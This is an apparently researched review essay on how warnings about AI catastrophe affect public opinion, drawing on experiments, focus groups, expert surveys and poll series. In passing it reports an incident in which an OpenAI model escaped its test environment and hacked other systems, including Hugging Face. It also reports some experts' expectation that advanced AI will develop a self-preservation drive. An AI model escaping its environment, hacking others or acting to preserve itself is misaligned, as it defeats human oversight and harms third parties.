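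These effects are large, but the article about risks was hardly a catastrophe warning. It covered jobs, health care, public safety and education, and one risk it described was that students might no longer learn to write. The researchers then asked people what they expected AI to do in those same four areas, so readers could repeat what they had just read. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so more inattentive people probably remained in that group, which makes the groups less comparable than they were when randomly assigned.

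In the same experiment, the article about risks raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by only 0.21 points, far less than it reduced their support for AI. It also lowered their trust in science by 0.22 points, measured by whether they thought science can overcome almost any problem or replaces old problems with new ones. Scientists who frighten people about AI may therefore slightly weaken the trust that makes later warnings by scientists persuasive.

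Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, for instance by saying that it "thinks", changes how people see it. Between January and May 2026, they paid Americans $16.50 each to read excerpts from three articles, pass a comprehension test, and answer questions before and after. The task took 38 minutes on average. They found that any immediate effect of the wording was small.

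Some participants in the study read a "Doomsday" packet, which was included to check that a single reading session could change people's minds. One excerpt predicted that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. The packet shifted readers' views substantially. Everyone else in the study also read about AI and answered questions twice, which makes them a better comparison than people who read nothing. But only 97 people read the Doomsday packet carefully enough to be counted, and few people outside a study would read several pages of warnings and then take a test on them.

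### Fearful and hopeful warnings

Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about existential threats were uniformly gloomy, and so was the Doomsday packet. Johanna varied the tone in an experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford, described in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping human control. The first dealt only with the danger, the second emphasised promising work on reducing it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

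The fearful article raised risk perception the most. Among its readers, 9% gave existential risk from AI the highest rating on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who gave the lowest rating was a third as large as in the control group. But readers found the fearful article less credible than the hopeful one, which limited its effect.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, though the differences between articles could be due to chance. The hopeful article seems to have raised support partly by making people think regulation would work. The fearful article raised support the most for a six-month pause in development. A warning that offers a remedy may therefore win as much support for regulation as a frightening one, while causing less alarm.

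Johanna warns that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each tone, so other differences between the articles could have produced the results. Readers of the fearful and hopeful articles said they were somewhat more likely to look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk, but those are only intentions. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages centred on extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation.

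### Before and after an article or a video

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness of threats to human survival, carried out some of the earliest tests. According to its *Paper Summary*, published in March 2023, Alexia Georgiadis showed 500 American and Dutch people an article or a video about AI and extinction. The items included a video of Elon Musk, a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's fears and two articles from the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% beforehand to 20.3% afterwards.

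Georgiadis also asked people to list the events most likely to cause human extinction. Depending on the item, between 26% and 64% of participants ranked AI higher afterwards or added it to their list for the first time, with an average of 40%. This measure overstates the message's effect because it counts everyone who moved AI up without subtracting those who moved it down, so people who answer carelessly can only add to the total. In their 1951 experiment on credibility, Hovland and Weiss subtracted the students who moved away from an article's position.

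In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items, each on 50 Americans, and added a question about concern on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Item | Rise in average estimate of extinction risk | Rise in average concern |
|---|---|---|
| Time essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky calling for AI to be shut down | 11 points | 1.3 |
| CNN interview with the AI scientist Stuart Russell | 9 points | 1.5 |
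| CNBC interview with Gary Marcus of New York University | 9 points | 1.3 |
| The Economist on how to stop AI going rogue | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| Fox News video of the White House responding to concerns | about 8 points | 0.7 |
| Time essay by Barten and Yampolskiy on uncontrollable AI | about 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article quoting an AI "godfather" on extinction | about 4 points | 0.9 |

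The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets have more effect, noting that more than 80% of participants expressed some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC or Time, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But the two Time essays were at opposite ends of the table for extinction risk. With only 50 people per item, much of the ranking could be due to chance. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, each average in the first column would have a margin of error of about ±5.5 points.

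Opinions about policy also changed. The Existential Risk Observatory reported separately that, among 300 Americans in the same round, the share who said AI laboratories should pause training systems more advanced than GPT-4 rose from 24% to 39%. Support for a government ban if the laboratories did not stop quickly rose from 22% to 35%. One of the Fox News items reduced the number who said yes.

### An evening at Harvard

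A more recent before-and-after study tested a live argument. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. One counterargument was that language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

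Soares and Kestin report their own audience survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered both before and after the event. These respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or permanently and severely disempower humanity, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

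That 20-point rise in the median overstates how much the audience changed. People chose from seven ranges, and the paper treats each answer as the midpoint of its range, so the median jumps from 50% to 70% when the middle answer moves from "40–60%" to "60–80%", even if most people's answers stay the same. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

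The change was concentrated among people who knew little about the subject:

| How much people had already heard about AI's existential risk | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

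This fits the prediction that a warning has more effect on people who have heard fewer of them. The groups had given similar estimates beforehand, so the newcomers' larger increase was not just the result of starting lower. The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their estimates. The figure for experts means very little because it comes from two people. Soares and Kestin asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when an hour of discussion might have changed how much people thought they had known. The pattern would be worth testing in lower-income countries, where fewer people may have heard these arguments, but results from a Harvard audience can't show whether it holds there.

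### What inflates a before-and-after result

People who attend a talk about human extinction are not typical of the public. The Harvard audience's median estimate before the talk was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, although only the audience was asked to assume that companies would be largely unimpeded. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in earlier surveys.

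Because the listeners chose to attend, the starting figure is a poor guide to public opinion. How this self-selection affected the change in their views is harder to predict. Sympathetic listeners may accept an argument more readily, but they may also have heard it before. Forty people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because they found Soares unconvincing, the matched sample makes the talk look more persuasive than it was.

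Online panels are self-selected too. A reader of the *Paper Summary* pointed out that unweighted Prolific samples are liberal and well educated, and that 74% of participants had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Hoes and Gilardi reduced this problem by balancing their samples for ideology and gender. Random assignment makes their groups comparable with one another, but not representative of the country.

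The Existential Risk Observatory's study also lacked a comparison group. People may revise a hasty first estimate simply because someone asks again, though other news is unlikely to explain a change in a study that lasts an hour. If another group had watched a video about volcanoes and its average estimate of extinction from AI had risen from 13.5% to 16%, the effect of the AI videos and articles would be 4.3 points, not 6.8. Nobody ran such a test, so the true correction could be larger, smaller or zero.

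Asking people to list causes of extinction has another weakness. Someone who has just watched a video about AI wiping out humanity will naturally think of AI a few minutes later, as Zaller's account of survey answers predicts, even if she considers extinction from AI very unlikely.

Demand effects are hardest to avoid when the purpose of a study is obvious. A participant who estimates the risk of extinction, watches a warning about it and then sees the same question again can easily guess what the researchers hope to find. Some will raise their estimate to be helpful or to avoid seeming inattentive. Soares and Kestin acknowledge that their audience may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk, and that anonymous polling reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it.

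Random assignment doesn't remove demand effects, because only one group reads about catastrophe and its members can guess why. Hoes and Gilardi's participants answered the questions only once, after the headlines, which helps because they had no earlier answer to revise. Any remaining demand effect would most likely push ratings in the same direction as the warning, so the quarter-point effect in their study is more likely to overstate than understate the change in people's beliefs.

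Giving the control group a similar task makes the experiment's purpose less obvious to participants. When Field tested readings about AI risk on AI experts, the comparison group read a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI that did not mention existential risk. In an experiment on science funding, *The As-If Machine* (2026) compared an interactive writing exercise with both an interactive placebo and an ordinary story. Hoes and Gilardi's control group saw no headlines, so some of the effect they measured could come from reading anything alarming about AI. Comparing the results with those of their group that read about present harms is one way to check this.

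### How long the effect lasts

None of these researchers surveyed their participants again days or weeks later, so these studies don't show how much of the effect lasts. Hoes and Gilardi excluded people who had taken part in one study from the next. Soares and Kestin ran their second survey at the end of the event. Johanna asked people whether they intended to read or talk about AI risk in the next six months, but did not check whether they had.

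The Existential Risk Observatory did not measure how long the effects lasted either, though it noted that "about half of the measured effects tend to persist". That figure comes from research on op-eds, not AI, which found that 15–20% of readers change their opinion after reading an op-ed and that about half of those changes last. The Observatory had earlier used it to estimate the reach of its own newspaper articles. It would be a guess to say that the effect of a warning about extinction fades at the same rate.

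Older research suggests that a warning's effect will fade somewhat, but not equally for every speaker. If the sleeper effect that Hovland and Weiss found also applies to warnings about AI, a survey on the day of a warning would exaggerate the lasting difference between the effects of trusted and distrusted speakers.

A follow-up would also need a comparison group. For example, people who read a warning might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 34% on average, and people who did not might put it at 30%. A month later, after news of a serious AI accident, the figures might be 38% and 37%. The warning's effect would have shrunk from 4 points to 1, while the accident raised estimates in both groups. Without the comparison group, the readers' rise from 34% to 38% would make the warning's effect seem to have grown.

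A single exposure also differs from life outside a study, where people may see similar warnings for years. Hou and colleagues point out that an effect too small to notice after one reading could still matter if it accumulates. The effect could also level off as the message becomes familiar, as the Harvard audience's answers would suggest. An experiment could test which happens by sending some people a warning every week and others only one.

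The Existential Risk Observatory has some evidence of change over a longer period, drawn from a new sample each time. Its surveys ask about 300 Americans for the three most likely causes of human extinction within a century and count how many mention AI or something similar without prompting. The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. These people had not just watched a warning, so the rise is not the kind of demand effect that is a concern in the Observatory's earlier tests. The Observatory calls the method "rough" and says that some participants do not take all the questions seriously. Over the same years, millions of people began using chatbots and news coverage of AI grew, and either could have led people to list AI even if no scientist had warned about it.

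## Scientists, executives and other messengers

Most tests of AI warnings change the speaker and the content together. In the Existential Risk Observatory's early study, some people watched Elon Musk and others watched a CNN report on Stephen Hawking, so any difference between the two groups could come from the speaker or the argument. A few teams have tried to isolate the messenger's effect by changing only the name attached to a message about AI, but apparently none has yet done this with a warning about human extinction.

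### The same message under different names

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested messages about AI's electricity use. It randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to read one of four short texts. Each text either described how AI saves energy or warned that its energy consumption rivals that of whole countries, and came from either a scientist or a news outlet. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The table shows how much each group's average rating differed from the control group's.

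| Message | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI uses a great deal of energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the texts shifted people's answers by 20 to 30 points, while changing the messenger shifted them by 2 points at most. Of the many outcomes Brodeur and colleagues measured, the messenger clearly affected only people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge. With so many comparisons, chance could easily produce one such result. The texts about high energy use also lowered people's expectations of what AI will do to humanity in general by 10.5 points, a statistically significant drop whichever messenger was named.

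This is fairly good evidence that swapping one respectable source for another matters little, but it only partly applies to catastrophe warnings. The news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions had a scientist behind the message, and neither messenger sells AI. Readers can also accept a figure for electricity use as settled whoever reports it, whereas a forecast of extinction depends heavily on the forecaster's judgement. Hovland and Weiss found a large gap when they compared Oppenheimer with Pravda, but those two differed far more in reputation than a scientist and a news outlet do.

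A more recent experiment in China includes AI companies among the messengers. In April 2026, 635 adults each saw one of twelve versions of an imitation post on the social network Weibo (Zhang, 2026, *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*). The post described either a "visible" or an "invisible" risk of AI and was attributed to one of six sources: an AI, scientists, a government, AI companies, traditional media or popular science influencers. Participants rated their trust in AI and in science before and after seeing the post, and the researchers also measured how credible they found the information and how much they feared AI. The data went online in June 2026 without results, and no paper reporting the results seems to have appeared.

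Even once its results are out, the Chinese experiment may be too small to show differences between messengers. Its 635 participants are split among six sources, about 106 for each, so the margin of error on the difference between any two sources is roughly 0.27 standard deviations. The five headlines about existential threats that Hoes and Gilardi tested had a standardised effect of perhaps 0.2 compared with reading nothing. The Chinese experiment could therefore miss a messenger effect as large as the effect of those headlines.

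Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise and emotion*, ran a similar experiment earlier with 102 students in China. The students read short negative posts about AI under invented Weibo profiles, only some of which looked like those of experts. They considered AI more useful and easier to use after an expert's negative post than after a non-expert's, perhaps because they took an expert's criticism as a sign that the technology was important enough to criticise. Their anxiety about AI depended on how heated the post was, whether or not an expert had written it. But each profile came with its own posts, so differences in wording could explain part of the result. The "experts" were also chosen from a mixed pool that included scientists, AI executives and people who recommend AI tools.

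*How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) describes an experiment in the United States that varied both the content and the source of messages about AI. The messages covered racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models, so this experiment also did not test warnings about catastrophe.

### Whom people trust about AI

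If the messenger matters at all, it should matter most where people trust one group much more than another. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked nationally representative samples of American adults to rate three kinds of scientists on thirteen qualities. These are four of them, with higher scores always more favourable:

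| Average score, from 1 to 5 | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Not causing unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

Respondents rated AI scientists lower than scientists in general, by 0.26 points on competence and 0.59 on trustworthiness. AI scientists scored lowest on unintended consequences, but this result is hard to interpret. Someone who thinks AI research is having effects that researchers did not intend already accepts part of what Hinton and Bengio say. She might rate AI scientists poorly as a profession and still believe the ones who criticise it. Walter and colleagues did not ask separately about scientists who issue warnings.

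Liberals and conservatives differ less in their ratings of AI scientists than in their ratings of climate scientists. Averaged across all thirteen ratings, liberals scored climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did. For AI scientists, the gap was 0.48 points in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. People trust AI scientists less than climate scientists, but a warning from an AI scientist can be nearly as credible to conservatives as to liberals.

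The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) is more favourable to researchers. In a survey of 2,000 American adults, 69% included AI researchers and international bodies among the sources they would trust most for guidance on AI safety. AI companies and their leaders ranked much lower. The Institute has an interest in this result because it organised two of the open letters that researchers signed. Still, the result can be reconciled with that of Walter and colleagues. The Institute specified researchers at universities and non-profits, which excludes the people who build AI for a living. It also asked whom people trusted most, and a group can rank first with only moderate trust if the other groups are trusted less.

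Companies do seem to be trusted less. In a Pew Research Center poll quoted by the Institute, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In June 2026, when Anthropic and the US government were arguing over the safety of a new model, the polling company Verasight asked Americans which of the two they trusted more to judge it. According to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% did not know enough to have an opinion. With so many undecided, a company's reputation could still improve or worsen considerably.

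### Agreement with a named forecaster

People who distrust AI companies often agree with predictions by the companies' leaders. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) describes a survey of 2,000 UK adults. Respondents read a 2025 forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI might wipe out half of entry-level office jobs within five years, and 56% agreed with it. Only 25% agreed with the World Economic Forum that by 2030 AI would create twice as many jobs as it displaces.

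In the same survey, 57% thought that AI would eliminate far more jobs than it creates. People who hold that view will tend to agree with Amodei and reject the Forum's forecast, even if they had never heard of either. The two forecasts also differ in content, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the names or show that Amodei is more persuasive.

To find out what effect Amodei's name had, the pollster would have to show other respondents the same prediction without it. If 50% of them agreed, his name would have raised agreement by 6 points, and if 60% agreed, it would have lowered it by 4. The 56% is compatible with either. This experiment would not measure any earlier influence he had, since some people may expect mass unemployment because they saw reports of his prediction in 2025. Similarly, the 59% of Americans who told Rethink Priorities that they agreed with the Center for AI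 Safety's statement on extinction may have agreed because of the people who signed it, or because they already thought so.

Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) tested whether naming a messenger changes support for a proposal, though the messenger was a politician. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund. Half the respondents read about the proposal with his name on it and half without. Support was 69% without the name and 64% with it, a difference about as large as the margin of error. Among Republicans, support fell from 59% to 48%.

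An endorser's name can apparently matter more when the endorser belongs to one political side. AI safety campaigners have been gathering endorsers from both sides. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute as saying that Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders are all "fighting for the same thing". By Zaller's account this is sensible, because listeners who see allies and opponents on the same list can't easily reject the message out of party loyalty. It also seems that nobody has tested whether such a list persuades more people than a scientist's name alone.

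### The charge that executives' warnings are marketing

An executive who calls his own product dangerous appears to be speaking against his interests, which ought to make him more believable. Critics think he is serving those interests, because the warning also advertises the product's power to investors. Such warnings can also help with lobbying. Amba Kak, who advised the US Federal Trade Commission on AI, argues in AI Now Institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash* that public fear has made it impossible for AI companies to oppose every regulation. She says the next best move is "to place yourself in the driver's seat".

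Many Americans share this suspicion. When Verasight asked about the regulations that AI companies have proposed for their own industry, 43% thought they were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, and 15% thought they were meant to do both equally. The rest were unsure. The question was only about proposed rules, though, and people who distrust those rules may still believe executives' warnings.

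Focus groups run by Engagious, a research firm, provide some evidence about the warnings themselves. In July 2026, Engagious told participants that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three names with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face. This was much more persuasive. Many participants were horrified, and most of them had not heard about the incident before.

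Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script between the two rounds, and it did not assign people to the scripts at random. It is also unclear why conservatives were unmoved in July. They may have suspected a sales pitch, disliked the three men or wanted something more concrete than a forecast. Still, the groups suggest that many of the people campaigners most want to reach see an executive's name as a weak reason to worry, and that an event can persuade them when the name does not.

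Defenders of the warnings point to people who lost money by making them. The clearest case is Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly warned about extinction. Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly those at Google, had worked at their companies for years and presumably kept their stock.

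Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he could profit if warnings like his make the whole industry look more valuable, and lose money if they bring strict rules. On balance, his resignation is good evidence that he means what he says. It is weaker evidence that he is right, since people also give up money for mistaken beliefs, and it isn't evidence that the executives who stay are sincere. But because he issued his warning as he was leaving, it does show that marketing is not the only reason someone inside an AI company might issue one.

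The charge can also be tested against what people say when they have less to sell. If executives exaggerate the danger to promote their products, their estimates should be higher than those of independent scientists. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the probabilities that well-known figures have given for an AI catastrophe:

| Who | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.9% |
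| Eliezer Yudkowsky, campaigner and author | more than 95% |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | 10–30% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist | 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist | 10–20% |
| Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist | less than 0.01% |

The two executives' estimates are close to Hinton's and Bengio's and far below those of Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky, neither of whom runs an AI company. The lowest estimate comes from a man who was employed by one of the largest AI companies. This is a small list of famous people who don't all mean the same thing by catastrophe, so it can't show that none of them exaggerate. But their estimates don't show the pattern expected if executives' warnings were marketing.

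It is also unclear how well warnings work as advertising. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, the texts about high energy use made people say they would use AI less. Students in China considered AI more useful after an expert's negative post, which better fits the charge that warnings are advertising. But the critics mostly have investors in mind, and neither experiment involved investors. The researchers also didn't tell participants what a speaker stood to gain or lose by warning them. Doing so would be the most direct way to find out whether the charge or the reply to it changes minds.

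### What AI researchers worry about and what they think possible

A warning signed by scientists persuades partly because readers assume that other scientists agree, an assumption that O'Donovan and colleagues dispute. In the summer of 2024 they asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 answered. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Only 3.4% named existential risk, fewer than named hype (5.1%).

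The 3% depends somewhat on how the team sorted the answers. They put worries about aligning and controlling AI (4.0%), very advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety (1.6%) and the loss of human agency (1.0%) in separate categories. Ananya Karanam, who read and coded the answers, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" and mentions the larger group that worried about control. All five categories together cover at most 12%, which is still a small minority. The total could be lower because one answer could go into as many as three of them.

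The survey that asked researchers for probabilities seems to contradict this. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Each researcher randomly received one of three versions of a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". One had no time limit, one covered the next 100 years, and one asked about humans becoming unable to control advanced AI. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version. Between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

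A researcher can answer both surveys truthfully. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will end humanity this century and is nearly certain that it will fill the next election campaign with fake videos. She would write "misinformation" when asked for the one thing that worries her most, and "5%" when asked for the probability of extinction. The probability question measures risk perception, while the worry question measures something closer to salience. American voters also give very different answers to these two kinds of question.

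This must be common. If the researchers in the two surveys had similar opinions, at least 38% would give a very bad outcome a 10% chance or more, but at most 12% would name anything like it as their main worry. So at least two-thirds of those who think the danger is that high would put some other problem first. Field found a similar mix of views in a survey of 111 AI experts, where 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These figures total 120%, so at least about a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both.

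Each camp has criticised the other's methods. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the probability survey because he thought many of its questions took the "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Others pointed out that organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that takes the danger very seriously, had helped fund the survey.

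Grace answers some of this in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have left in annoyance. Her strongest evidence is that researchers who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5% as everyone else. A greater willingness to take part among worried people would not explain that. She also notes that 15% of the researchers she contacted responded, compared with 4% for O'Donovan and colleagues. The 7.6% that O'Donovan and colleagues report is the share who started their survey, and they analysed answers from only about 4% of the people they invited.

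Grace has the stronger argument about who answered, but O'Donovan and colleagues have a fair point about what the answers mean, because knowing how to train a language model doesn't give a researcher a special method for forecasting the end of humanity. Grace herself treats the figures as rough guesses that at least disprove the claim that nobody in the field is worried. Both surveys predate the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026, which may have changed many researchers' minds.

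Experts disagree about substance as well as wording. The experts in Field's study tended to fall into two groups, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that expects it to become an uncontrollable agent. Members of the first group tended to believe that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, while members of the second expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. The least worried experts also knew the least about AI safety research. Field takes this as a reason to explain the basic concepts better, but people who are already worried are also more likely to study them.

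### When the public sees experts disagree

One newspaper can truthfully report that the typical AI researcher sees a 5% chance of extinction, and another that only 3% of researchers name it as their biggest worry. A reader who sees both reports will probably think that experts disagree more than they do, but it is uncertain how this affects her own concern.

The closest experiments are about natural hazards. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with 599 residents of China, who received disaster warnings from the government, an AI system or both. When the two sources agreed, people trusted the warning more and were more willing to protect themselves. When the sources conflicted, people leaned towards the more serious warning, partly because they thought about how much they might regret ignoring the danger. If people responded to warnings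 about AI catastrophe in the same way, public disagreement between experts would not reassure them much. But sheltering from a storm takes little effort, whereas giving up the benefits of AI could be a major sacrifice. People also soon learn whether a storm warning was right, while a forecast of AI catastrophe might stay unresolved for decades.

Studies of AI itself offer weaker evidence. In YouGov's survey, the critics' reply hardly changed support for a pause. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that a Harvard audience's average estimate of the danger rose even though the audience spent more time listening to objections than to the warning. The estimate might have risen further without the objections, but no second audience heard Nate Soares's warning alone.

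No published experiment seems to have compared concern among people shown only a catastrophe warning with concern among people shown the same warning and a sceptic's reply. Such an experiment should test more than one kind of reply. A critic who says that extinction is practically impossible disputes readers' estimate of the danger, while one who says that most researchers are preoccupied with other things might only lower AI's rank among readers' worries.

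## Opinion polls before and after real warnings

The experiments show that a warning can change people's answers within minutes. To find out whether real warnings have changed opinion across a country, researchers need polls that ask the same question in the same words before and after a warning. They also need to check when people answered, because a poll published the week after a warning may have been conducted before it. Few polls about AI have both repeated their wording and collected answers on both sides of a warning.

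### The jump in 2023

Pew has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists the results with their fieldwork dates:

| Fieldwork | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
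| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Between December 2022 and August 2023, the share who were more concerned rose by 14 points. In 2026 Pew questioned 3,488 people, with a margin of error of ±1.8 points. If the 2022 and 2023 waves were about as precise, the margin on the difference between them is

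√(1.8² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.5 points

The jump is more than five times as large. Chance alone could explain it only if Pew had surveyed just a hundred or so people each time.

The open letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction both came out between those two waves, but other events in that period could also have changed opinion. ChatGPT had been public for less than two weeks when the December fieldwork began. Over the next eight months OpenAI released GPT-4, millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time, and AI became a constant subject in the news. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, recalls that when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, AI was "mostly a story of astonishment". Comparing these results with those from a country that got the chatbots but never heard the warnings would help separate their effects, but the chatbots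 and the warnings spread together.

Age differences also confirm that Pew's question is a poor guide to fear of catastrophe. In April 2023, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. In Pew's survey that August, the pattern was reversed, with 42% of adults under 30 more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 61% of the oldest group.

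YouGov's extinction question is closer to what the signatories were warning about, and YouGov has repeated it:

| Fieldwork | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% |

The one-sentence statement on extinction appeared on 30 May 2023, between the second and third of these polls. When YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults the question that November, concern was three points lower than in April, a change about as large as sampling error could produce. The two April polls found the same level of concern, although people in the first, on 3 April, had just answered a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which could have raised the figure. YouGov moved that question later in the second poll.

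The statement apparently did not cause a lasting rise in concern about extinction, unless something else lowered concern at the same time. It may have caused a rise that faded within six months. The polls can't show whether the letter calling for a pause raised concern, because both April polls came after it and YouGov had no earlier reading.

The later polls help to show how much this series moves without a major warning. YouGov (2025) reported a six-point rise between March and June 2025, when none of the big collective statements came out. Each poll had a margin of error of about ±4 points, so some of that rise may be chance. A six-point rise between polls taken before and after an open letter would therefore not be enough to show that the letter caused it.

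### What the flat years suggest

Pew's figure stayed between 50% and 52% from August 2023 to June 2026, although warnings continued throughout. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The call to prohibit superintelligence followed in October 2025, and in February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team, writing that "the world is in peril".

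These warnings may have mostly reached people who had already heard them. Pew's question may also have missed growing alarm, because someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times. Pew also polls once a year, in summer, so it would miss any effect that lasted only a few weeks. It didn't ask again until eight months after the superintelligence statement.

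The total also hides large changes that cancel out. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, break the series down by age:

| More concerned than excited | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 39% | 55% |
| Aged 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 51% |
| Aged 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 56% | 47% |
| Aged 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% | 59% |

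In 2023 concern rose by a similar amount at every age, which is consistent with everyone reacting to the same news. Since 2024 it has risen by 16 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 9 among those aged 50 to 64. Worry about jobs is a likely reason for the rise among the young. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs grew from 61% to 73% over the same two years, and McClain and Park put this worry in their headline. People of all ages could hear the same catastrophe warnings, so the warnings alone would not easily explain why concern rose among the young and fell among the middle-aged.

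Other pollsters don't find a plateau. Gallup (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The plateau in Pew's results may therefore be partly due to how Pew worded its question.

### Coxon, Hubinger and 110 million views

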